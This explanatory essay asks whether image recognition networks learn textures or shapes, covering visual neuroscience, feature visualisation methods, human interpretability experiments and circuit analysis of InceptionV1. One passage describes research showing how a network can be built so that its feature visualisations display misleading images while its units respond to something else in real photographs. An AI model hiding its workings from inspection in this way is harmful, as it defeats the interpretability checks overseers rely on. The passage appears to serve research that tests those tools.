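# Do image recognition networks learn textures, or edges and shapes?

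## What is the edge-and-shape account, and what would it mean to learn textures instead?

An image recognition network is a computer program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label for what the picture shows, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of numbers inside the program until it labels a large collection of photographs correctly. Whatever rules the program uses to recognize a cat come from this adjustment, not from a programmer.

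Researchers disagree about what those rules are. Textbooks usually say that the network detects edges, joins edges into shapes, shapes into parts such as wheels and ears, and parts into objects. On a rival account, the network does build complicated patterns out of simple ones, but the patterns resemble textures (fur, feathers, brickwork, and stranger ones that have no name) and need not match any part or shape a person would pick out. Most of the argument concerns the convolutional network, the design that came to dominate image recognition after 2012 and that newer designs have since replaced for some purposes.

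### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue brightness. The first layer passes filters over these grids, each a small block of weights, say three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the results.

A greyscale image is a single grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right gives a sum of 3 over a patch with a black left column and a white right column, 0 over even grey, and −3 over a patch with white on the left and black on the right. Rectification, f(z) = max(0, z), then replaces every negative sum with zero, so the filter responds strongly to vertical edges with the dark side on the left and little or not at all to most other patterns.

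The network applies the same filter at every position in the image. The filter's responses across the image form a channel, and the filter at one position is a unit. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a *Nature* review of deep learning that the weights are reused because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere.

The second layer applies filters to the first layer's channels in the same way. If the first layer has 64 channels, a three-by-three filter in the second has 9 × 64 = 576 weights, and it can combine a vertical edge in one position with a horizontal edge in another. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. With three-by-three filters, that region grows from 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer to 5 × 5 in the second and 7 × 7 in the third. Pooling makes the receptive field grow faster. A typical pooling step keeps only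 the largest response in each two-by-two block of a channel, which halves the grid in each direction, so moving one position on the new grid covers two on the old. Pooling also discards a little information about position, since the largest response could have come from any of the four places in the block.

After many such layers the network has a list of numbers, a(1), a(2) and so on, that summarise the image. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that recurs throughout this literature, each of these numbers is the average of one channel over all positions. The final layer is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum for each class c:

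score(c) = w(c,1)·a(1) + w(c,2)·a(2) + … + b(c)

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a fluffy white dog, LeCun and colleagues report scores of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon (a toy spaniel), 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. Training compares such scores with the correct label, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Most of the networks in this debate learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The labels name objects but don't describe their edges, parts or fur, so researchers have to examine the filters in the middle layers to find out what they detect.

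### Where the ladder comes from

The edge-and-shape account is older than the networks it describes. In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) projected patterns of light onto a screen in front of anaesthetised cats and recorded the firing of 303 single cells. They classed 233 of them as "simple". A simple cell's receptive field has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side with straight boundaries between them, so the cell fires most to a slit, a bar or an edge at one place and one angle. For cells that preferred a slit, turning it by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply. The −1, 0, +1 filter above is a crude copy of a simple cell. The remaining 70 cells, classed as "complex", also preferred a particular angle, but the line could fall anywhere within a wider region.

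Hubel and Wiesel suggested that the difference would arise if several simple cells with the same preferred angle and slightly different positions all fed one complex cell. They also speculated that a cell at a still higher stage could take input from complex cells and respond to a whole form wherever it appeared. They called even the simpler wiring diagrams "obviously tentative".

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned the conjecture into a working program. The neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, which detect features, with layers of C-cells, which respond strongly whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does. These are close ancestors of filtering and pooling. In Fukushima's example, the letter A, cells in the first stage detect the peak at the top and two other fragments of the letter. A cell in the next stage responds only if all three fragments are in roughly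 the right arrangement. After Fukushima had presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, without labels, the last layer had one cell for each digit, which responded regardless of the digit's position.

Fukushima conceded that the Hubel–Wiesel hierarchy "does not hold in its original form", since some complex cells receive their input directly from the relay station below the cortex, but he kept it as a picture of the main flow of information. More importantly for this question, the neocognitron's images contained only pen strokes on a grid of 16 by 16 points. They had no surface texture, so shape was the only thing to learn. The program's success therefore doesn't show what a similar machine would learn from photographs, which contain both shape and texture.

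By 2015 this hierarchy, from edges to parts to objects, had become the standard description of networks trained on photographs. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first layer typically represents edges at particular orientations and locations, and the second detects "motifs", or particular arrangements of edges. The third "may assemble motifs into larger combinations" corresponding to parts of familiar objects, and later layers would detect objects as combinations of parts. People who repeat this passage tend to drop hedges such as "typically" and "may". LeCun and colleagues connect the hierarchy to a claim that natural images are built the same way, with edges forming motifs, motifs forming parts, and parts forming objects. That seems right about images, but they assert more than they test that a network trained only to give correct labels will learn the same structure.

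Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) named this view the "shape hypothesis" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Besides the 2015 review, they cite the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who wrote in 2015 that high-level units seem to learn to represent the shapes found in natural images.

### A hierarchy without parts

The texture account is compatible with the hierarchy. The network's design guarantees that later layers compute their responses from earlier ones and cover more of the image, but it doesn't guarantee that the intermediate results are shapes.

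For example, suppose a second-layer unit takes input from two channels, one for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, over a three-by-three window. If its weights are positive for vertical edges along the left of the window and horizontal edges along the top, and negative everywhere else, it detects a top-left corner. Its response drops sharply if the same edges are rearranged within the window. If the weights are instead positive and equal at all nine positions in both channels, its response is proportional to the total amount of vertical and horizontal edge in the window, wherever the edges lie, which is a crude measure of texture. Both units are in the second layer of a hierarchy and take edges as input, and training could produce either.

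Repeating the second recipe over several layers produces rich patterns: stripes of a certain coarseness, stripes next to fuzz, dark round blobs scattered in fuzz. Some of these might coincide with things that have names, while others might help tell 1,000 classes apart without corresponding to anything a person would mention. Some units are also likely to fall in between, depending heavily on arrangement over short distances and much less over long ones. Pooling encourages this. Fukushima noticed that in the neocognitron, the upper part of a pattern could match at one location and the lower part at another, and the program would still count the whole as a match. Fukushima presented this tolerance of distortion as a virtue, and it is one for handwriting, but with enough tolerance a match no longer depends on the arrangement at all.

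The "texture hypothesis" of Geirhos and colleagues is narrower than this rival account. It holds that object textures matter more than global object shapes for a network's recognition of objects, but it leaves open what the network's middle layers represent.

### Texture, local shape and global shape

In everyday speech, texture is how a surface feels or looks, but vision science has a more exact notion that goes back to the researcher Béla Julesz. *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) recounts the history. In 1962 Julesz proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if certain statistics of their pixels match. First-order statistics measure how common each brightness is. Second-order statistics measure how often two pixels a given distance and direction apart have a given pair of brightnesses,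 third-order statistics do the same for triples, and so on. Julesz and colleagues later proposed that matching second-order statistics was enough, then disproved this by constructing textures that looked plainly different despite having identical statistics up to second and even third order.

The general idea survived the failure of those versions. Portilla and Simoncelli state it like this: there is some set of measurements φ₁, φ₂, … such that if two textures X and Y have the same average value on every one of them,

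E[φₖ(X)] = E[φₖ(Y)] for all k,

then X and Y look the same to a human observer under fixed viewing conditions. Their own measurements are mostly correlations between the responses of oriented filters at neighbouring positions, angles and scales. To test the set, they start from random noise, adjust it until its measurements match those of a real texture, and look at the result. One clear mismatch to the eye is strong evidence that the set is missing something, whereas a good match only adds some support.

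A texture is a pattern that one can describe with statistics that stay roughly the same across a region, whatever the exact positions of its elements. Averages over the region can serve as such statistics because they don't preserve information about where anything in it was.

A photograph of a cat shows texture, local shape and global shape. The texture is the tabby fur, where swapping two patches of flank changes nothing important. The local shapes are those of small parts, such as the point of an ear, the curve of a claw, or an eye with its slit pupil. The global shape is the outline of the whole animal and the arrangement of its parts, with the ears above the eyes and the head and tail at opposite ends of the back. Cutting the photograph into tiles and shuffling them destroys the global shape but preserves the fur and any eye or ear that fits inside a tile. If the whole cat is painted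 black on a white background, the fur disappears and the outline remains.

Writers define these terms differently. Geirhos and colleagues count as "object shape" all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the silhouette. People often describe the dispute as a choice between texture and shape, which leaves no category for local shape. A cat's eye that stays intact when an image is cut into tiles and shuffled is a shape in the ordinary sense, but a network that relied on eyes and ignored their positions would be classed as texture-based in some experiments.

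The border between texture and shape is also unclear because it depends on scale. "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale," Kriegeskorte says in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Fur, for example, is made of hairs that are each a curve with a definite form. In the same article, the vision scientist John Tsotsos describes texture as groups of line segments that line up in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat one bottle as an object with a shape, but a picture crowded with bottles as a bottle texture. *Textures vs Non-Textures* notes that people see gravel as a texture and a single stone as a thing.

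Finding edge detectors in a network's first layer therefore doesn't favor either account, because outlines and fur are both made up of edges. The curve detectors that researchers later found in slightly later layers don't settle the question either, because a curve can be part of a cat's back or a single hair. The accounts differ on whether the network's response depends on how these pieces are arranged relative to one another, and over what distance.

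### Three questions that run together

"Does the network use texture or shape?" can mean at least three things: what individual units respond to, what information a whole layer contains, or what the final decision depends on. Different experiments answer these questions.

Researchers learn what a unit responds to by finding the images that activate it most strongly. They learn what a layer contains by recording all its responses and training a separate, simple classifier to predict some property from them, such as the object's outline. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains that information, though it may be spread over hundreds of units, none of which responds to outlines in particular. The classifier has to be simple because a complex one might find the outline even from raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about the layer. Researchers learn what the network's decision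 depends on by changing the picture and checking whether the label changes, for instance by replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin.

The formula for the final layer shows that a channel can respond to shape but have little effect on the label. Suppose a(7) is high whenever the image has a cat-shaped outline, so the layer contains information about global shape. If the weight w(c,7) is close to zero for every class c, the outline has almost no effect on the label through that channel. Examining only what a(7) responds to would not reveal this.

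Some findings that look contradictory may therefore answer different questions. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to shape, and that these networks account for human judgements of shape on test images where earlier models mostly failed. Another paper is titled *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Both can be true, because a network's layers can be sensitive to shape without the network basing its classifications on it. The second paper notes that deeper units receive input from larger areas, which gives the network access to relations between distant regions. But the network doesn't necessarily use them. Kriegeskorte similarly told Quanta Magazine that the design allows a network to integrate local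 features into global shape, but that training on standard images does not automatically make this happen.

Careful researchers can also slip from the question of how a network decides to the question of what it represents. Geirhos and colleagues measured which category a network chose, which is evidence about its decisions, but in their abstract they describe a network that "learns a texture-based representation". The choices alone do not establish this, since a network could preserve a cat's outline through all of its layers and still use the fur to choose the label.

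## How do researchers find out what a unit responds to, and can the pictures be trusted?

The edge filter from the first layer is easy to interpret because each of its nine weights applies to one pixel. A unit in a middle layer is harder to interpret because its weights connect it to many channels in the layer below, and researchers would first need to know what those channels detect. They therefore usually look for images that make the unit respond strongly, either by searching a collection of photographs or by computing images from scratch. Many of the computed images look like textures, but how much this reveals about what the units detect depends on how researchers make the images.

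### Photographs that excite a unit

The simplest method is to run the network on a large collection of photographs, record how strongly one channel responds to each, and sort the photographs by response. Those at the top of the list, or crops of them, are the channel's dataset examples. They are real images, and a researcher can also look further down the list to see which ones produce a moderate response.

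A photograph contains much more than what the unit responds to. If the top nine photographs all show dogs on lawns, the unit might detect dogs, snouts, fur or grass. Whole photographs reveal even less about early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studies a newer design that cuts the image into patches, reports that an early feature often responds to only a few patches, sometimes just one. The paper therefore shows the patches each feature responds to most strongly instead of whole images.

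Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to show which parts of a photograph had produced a response. They fed the photograph through the network, set all but one of the responses in the layer of interest to zero, and then ran the layers backwards. To reverse a filter, they applied the same filter flipped vertically and horizontally. To reverse pooling, they recorded the position of the largest response in each block during the forward pass and put the values back in those positions. They also set negative values to zero at every layer. The result is a deconvolution image, a version of the photograph that contains mainly the structures that produced that one response.

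For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine top photographs seemed to have little in common. The deconvolution images showed that the channel was responding to the grass in the background. As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and measured the response at each position. The response fell sharply when the square covered the region that the deconvolution image had highlighted.

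That is good evidence about where in the photograph the response comes from, but weaker evidence about what matters there, since a square over a dog's face hides the fur, the eyes and their arrangement together. The deconvolution image is also built using pooling positions recorded from the photograph, so it keeps some of the photograph's layout. A neat dog's face in that image therefore doesn't show that the unit responds only when the parts of the face are in their usual places.

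### Climbing the gradient

The other approach starts without a photograph. Researchers call it feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, and they usually trace it to a 2009 technical report by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues. It begins with an image of random noise. An algorithm computes the gradient, a list that gives, for every pixel, how much the unit's response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the step as

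x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x,

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response and η is the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but it changes the weights and leaves the images alone. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

Some limit on the image is necessary, because otherwise the pixel values can grow without end. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for the image I that maximises

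S(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S(I) is the score of a class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily to penalise large values. They measured pixel values from the average training image, so zero meant "average" and not "black".

For example, while the edge filter's response is positive, it equals the weighted sum w·x, and its gradient is the list of weights w. Each step therefore darkens the left column, brightens the right column and leaves the middle alone. With the penalty, the gradient becomes w − 2λx, which reaches zero when x = w/(2λ). Feature visualisation works perfectly in this case because the finished picture is a copy of the filter, with λ setting only the contrast. Deeper in the network, the response is no longer a simple weighted sum, so its gradient changes from step to step and different starting images can lead to different pictures.

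Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's raw score rather than its probability, because the probability can rise either by adding evidence for that class or by removing evidence for other classes. When they maximised the probability instead, the pictures were less clear.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that an image made by the older method, deconvolution, is almost the same as the gradient of the unit's response to a particular photograph. The two differ only in how they handle rectification. Deconvolution removes negative values from the backward signal, while the gradient removes the signal wherever the unit below was inactive in the forward pass.

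### Why the first result is noise

In practice, the plain method fails. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), which became the standard account of the technique, describes the resulting images as full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. The paper compares these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a network to give a wrong answer.

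They admit that nobody fully understands the patterns, but they think layers that skip positions are part of the cause. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 contribute to two responses each, and pixels 2, 4 and 6 to only one. Other things being equal, the gradient will be larger at every second pixel, and following it for thousands of steps will produce a fine grid. Max pooling has a similar effect because it passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest value in each block.

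The number of pixels also matters. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If each value shifts slightly in the direction that increases the unit's response, these changes can add up to a large response even though the image contains nothing a person would recognize.

So researchers add restrictions, called regularisers, to keep the image closer to one the network might be given. Each restriction also changes the picture in its own way.

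One family of methods penalises fine detail. Total variation, for example, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image after each step has much the same effect. This removes noise, but an edge is also a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels, so these methods suppress real edges too. That is a problem when the pictures are used to find out whether a network detects edges.

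A second remedy is to transform the image slightly at random before each step. *Feature Visualization* uses 2,560 steps, and before each one it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. This removes patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place, and most of the noise disappears. It also biases the finished picture towards things that still excite the unit after a small shift or turn. If a unit were as sensitive to angle as Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, the picture would understate that sensitivity.

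Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and adjusted the strength of each wave instead of individual pixels. They rescaled the waves so that coarse structure could develop quickly and fine structure only slowly. They treated colour similarly, using the correlations between colours in the training photographs. In theory, this changes which of many good images the algorithm reaches first, but not which images are best. They could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also acted as a regulariser, though it did seem to reduce the noise when they switched off all other regularisers.

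The strongest restriction is a learned prior. A researcher trains a second network, called a generator, to produce realistic pictures and searches only among the pictures it can produce. The results look like photographs, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. If the generator only produces eyes in pairs above a nose, the picture for a unit that detects single eyes may show a whole face.

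*I know it when I see it* (2017) applies this objection to the whole method. It argues that the pictures mean nothing to a viewer without regularisation, and that regularisation is itself an interpretation, made by the researcher before anyone looks at the picture. That seems right, but we can still learn something from the pictures, because most regularisation favours smoothness or realism in general and would not by itself produce feathers for one channel and wheels for another.

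### One position, a whole channel or a whole layer

A researcher must also decide what to maximise, and this choice bears directly on the argument about textures. Write a(x, y, z) for the response of channel z at position (x, y). The common options are:

- one unit: a(x, y, z) at a single position
- one channel: the sum of a(x, y, z) over all positions
- one layer: the sum of a(x, y, z)² over all positions and all channels
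- one class: the score of that class in the final layer.

Maximising a layer produces the pictures known as DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They started from a photograph instead of noise. The method squares each activation a, and the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the channels that already respond most strongly to the photograph get the most weight in each change to the image. If part of a cloud slightly activates a channel for birds, the algorithm makes that part more birdlike, the channel responds more, and after many rounds a detailed bird appears in the sky. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and higher layers produced animals, partly because the network's training images were mostly of animals. These pictures show what a layer can amplify in a given photograph, but little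 about what any one unit responds to.

The same post shows why the class objective is useful. When Mordvintsev and colleagues maximised the score for "dumbbell", the pictures showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images might never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Dataset examples alone would not have revealed that the network used the arm, since a photograph of a lifted dumbbell includes an arm either way.

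To picture a single feature, researchers have mostly maximised a whole channel rather than one unit. Maximising one unit of the top-left corner detector from the previous section draws one corner inside the unit's receptive field, since changes elsewhere don't affect the unit. Maximising the channel rewards a corner at every position, so the best picture repeats as many corners as will fit and has much the same statistics everywhere.

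That pattern is a texture by the definition this debate uses, yet the unit detects a shape and would stop responding if the pieces of the corner were rearranged. A channel that measured the total amount of vertical and horizontal edge would also give a uniform pattern. The channel objective tends to produce a texture-like picture in both cases, so the picture does little to distinguish between them. A channel of eye detectors likewise produces an image crowded with eyes. *DeepDream at the Neuron Level*, a personal project page, makes the related criticism that real images hardly ever contain the same feature at every location.

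Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the channel objective for most of their pictures. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes the pictures from one fairly early layer as complex but very local textures, and notes that maximising a single unit often helps from a later layer onwards, where the features are more complicated. A description like "textures" for an early layer may be correct, but readers should check which objective produced the pictures before treating it as a finding about the units.

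Maximising one unit removes most, but perhaps not all, of this problem. If the algorithm keeps shifting the image by a dozen pixels or so, a pattern that repeats over that distance will score well after every shift, while a single small corner will sometimes miss the unit. So a little repetition in a single unit's picture could still come from the method. A more informative test would be to cut up the picture, rearrange the pieces within the receptive field, and measure whether the response falls.

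The opposite mistake also happens, when a picture appears to show an object part but the channel is closer to a texture detector. In *Feature Visualization*, the picture for one channel had two eyes and downward curves, and looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then computed several pictures at once, with an added reward for being different from one another. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had curves that bent upwards. The dataset examples included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The researchers concluded that the channel responded mostly to fur.

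Their reward for difference has a quirk of its own. It compares two pictures by their Gram matrices, tables of how strongly each pair of channels responds together, summed over all positions:

G(i, j) = Σ a(x, y, i) · a(x, y, j), with the sum over x and y.

Because the sum discards position, the reward depends on differences in texture statistics rather than arrangement as such. It can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) instead produced variety by starting the optimisation from different groups of training images. For the class "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several yellow ones, and green ones on the plant.

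### Can people use the pictures?

For years the main evidence for feature visualisation was that the pictures looked meaningful. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such pictures help people predict what a network does. It used GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, the network used in most work on feature visualisation. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it strongly. The reference images were either computed pictures or photographs.

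Participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with computed pictures, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, they reached 92 per cent and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap remained when participants saw only one reference image (roughly 65 per cent with computed pictures and 73 per cent with photographs). People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than others. Participants also did not do significantly better on channels that the method's inventors had picked out as especially interpretable than on random ones, which is mildly reassuring about published pictures.

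The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that real images are the right test because people want to understand how networks respond to them. That is reasonable, but a participant can match dogs on lawns with another dog on a lawn without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass. Computed pictures are meant to separate the two. The experiment also used the channel objective, so it tested the repetitive kind of computed picture.

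Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed this gap in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the channel more. To choose reliably, they had to know which part of the photograph the channel responded to.

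People who saw computed pictures were correct about 67 per cent of the time. Those who saw photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch scored 66 or 67 per cent. People who saw no reference images scored 60 per cent, and preferring the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored 63. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the other participants. Computed pictures are supposed to separate causes from things that merely go along with them, but this advantage did not show up in the results. The test is fairly crude, however, because a large square can hide a dog's head but can't separate the head's texture from its shape. Even a perfect score would not have settled what kind of feature the channel detects.

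Both experiments used an old network. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units, fewer of them have to do several jobs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in 2023 in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Their nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had been trained on 400 million images. They repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people.

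No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored around 80 per cent for most networks and, if anything, slightly lower for the newer designs. Computed pictures helped less than photographs for every network. The computed pictures worked better for a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand small adversarial changes than for the ordinary version, which fits the idea that the noise in the pictures and adversarial examples have a common source.

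The scores also depended on how extreme the test images were. In the easy version, one test photograph came from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme test photographs, scores dropped sharply even when the reference images were photographs, and fell close to chance when they were computed pictures. People had learned something about what excites a unit most, but it did not carry over well to the unit's ordinary range of responses. A name based on a unit's nine best images may also fail to describe those ordinary responses.

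### Networks built to mislead

Low scores could mean that people misread the pictures, but the pictures themselves can also be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network in which a unit responds to feathers in real photographs while its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

The trick needs a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. This is an easy distinction, because optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. Let F be the unit for feathers, D the unit for doughnuts and k a very large number. The circuit then computes, in effect,

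B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F − k·(1 − E))
A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Visualising A therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, even though A responds to feathers in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues applied this manipulation to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, and accuracy on ImageNet went from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a small change, they could make the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*.

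The researchers also used a second method, which needed no classifier. Computed pictures usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the response exceeds the range photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, this made the computed pictures for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

These circuits are mainly a proof that this can happen, since nobody builds an ordinary network this way. To look for something similar in an unmodified network, the researchers compared GoogLeNet's responses to photographs of a class with its responses to the computed picture for that class. They scored the similarity of the two response patterns at each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.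 The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so a computed cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of pizzas were. The score rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for pictures of whole classes made with one popular method. Such pictures have odd colours and repeated fragments, so the earliest layers could well process them differently from natural images, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Differences in the middle layers are more serious, because those layers are supposed to detect the parts and patterns that the pictures show. But the experiment tested only units in the final layer, where the correct answer is known. A picture made for a curve detector in an early layer passes through far fewer layers before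 it reaches the detector, so there are fewer places where its processing could differ from that of a natural image.

They also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Ideally, feature visualisation finds the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses. Suppose a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its response is lowest, at 0, when the input is 0 and highest, at 1, when the input is 1. One such unit might respond close to 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then rise sharply, while another might rise sharply at first and then slowly approach 1. Feature visualisation would give the same pictures for both, even though at an input of 0.5 the first unit's response is close to 0 and the second's is close to 1.

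The theorem generalises this. Someone who knows only the two extreme images and the unit's responses to them can always guess that the response to a new image is halfway between those two responses, and will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no other rule using the same information can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee to tell whether the new response is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. Such guarantees require strong assumptions, for example that the response changes very slowly as the image changes.

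This result concerns the worst case. It doesn't show that trained units behave as strangely as the examples in the proof, and most useful scientific methods lack such guarantees. But the gap it identifies matters in practice for the question of texture. Because the picture shows only what a unit responds to most strongly, a picture full of cat's eyes could come from a unit that responds only to eyes, or from one that responds almost as strongly to any dark blob surrounded by fuzz.

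### The defence, and newer methods

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who use feature visualisation, wrote in 2017 that it would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that a computed image establishes a causal link, since everything in it is there because it made the unit respond more. They use dataset examples to see how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also responds to something else. For units that detect curves, their best-studied case, they add five further arguments, including ones based on drawn test images and on reading the weights directly.

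The claim about causes needs a qualification, because parts of the picture are there only to satisfy the regularisers or to fill the other positions in the channel. But the general strategy answers much of the criticism. The circuit with the doughnut would fool someone who looked only at computed pictures, but the dataset examples would quickly expose it. The spoon among the dog fur is a real example of one method correcting the other. Geirhos and colleagues, who argue the opposite side, give similar advice. They recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, and always including real images. They add that someone with access to the network can manipulate dataset examples too.

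Photographs and computed images together don't test whether a unit's response depends on how parts are arranged, unless researchers add a test for that. Olah and colleagues remark that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. Photographs of cats and a computed image full of cat-like fragments are consistent with either.

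Recent work has mostly tried to make better pictures. *VITAL* (2025) replaces the usual penalties with a requirement that the picture produce responses inside the network distributed similarly to those for real images. In two studies with human participants, its pictures were easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made regularisers may bring in biases from outside the network, and that methods which use a text prompt to guide an image generator lose information when they turn the image into words. It proposes EnergyDPS, a method meant to avoid this loss.

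Other papers apply the old method to new targets. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that are spread across many units and separated out by a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It still uses random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and total variation. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses a network to predict activity in small regions of the human visual cortex and computes images that should excite a chosen region. It reports that these images do change the activity measured by a brain scanner. This is a demanding test, because there is no reason to expect meaningless noise that excites a network to excite a brain as well.

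More natural pictures are easier to describe, but, like photographs, they make it harder to tell what the unit responds to. If the picture shows a realistic cat, the unit could be responding to the outline, the eyes or only the fur.

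## What have researchers found in the layers of a trained network?

The weights leading into a unit can show whether its response depends on how the parts of a picture are arranged, at least over short distances, because a filter has a separate weight for each position in its window. A picture that excites the unit doesn't show this. Starting in 2018, Chris Olah and later a group of collaborators at OpenAI traced such weights through InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers designed in 2014. They use the term "circuit" for a set of features and the weights that connect them.

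By the middle of 2020 the group thought it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 channels quite well, including about 80 per cent of those in the early layers. The findings below are therefore more certain for the early layers than for the late ones.

### The first five layers

The first five layers have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 channels, or 1,056 in all. The group sorted them into families by looking at feature visualisations, dataset examples and the weights into and out of each channel. It suspected that some families reflected real divisions in the network, but acknowledged that others were only convenient groupings. The group studied some channels for months and many for only a few minutes.

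Most of the first layer matches the textbook description. *Distill*, a summary of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that 85 per cent of the filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, at various angles. The line filters are Gabor filters, which are like the −1, 0, +1 edge filter but fade towards their margins. They almost always come in pairs with opposite signs.

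The second layer combines the filters in these pairs. The edge filter responds to a vertical edge only if the dark side is on the left, and its negative responds only if the dark side is on the right, so a channel that adds the two detects the edge either way. InceptionV1 has a family of such channels, which resemble the complex cells of Hubel and Wiesel. The second layer's window covers only one position, so it can mix channels but can't combine information from different positions.

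The third layer of InceptionV1 has a three-by-three window, so it can combine features from neighboring positions. About a quarter of its channels detect lines, which are longer than the patterns that excite a Gabor filter. Others detect tiny curves or corners, and a single channel detects a very small circle. Texture channels also become a major part of this layer. They respond to cross-hatching, to fine detail in general or to coarse, smooth variation, and a handful respond to different textures on different sides of the receptive field. The same edge detectors therefore lead to both simple shapes and textures in this layer, whereas the textbook account describes edges leading to shapes.

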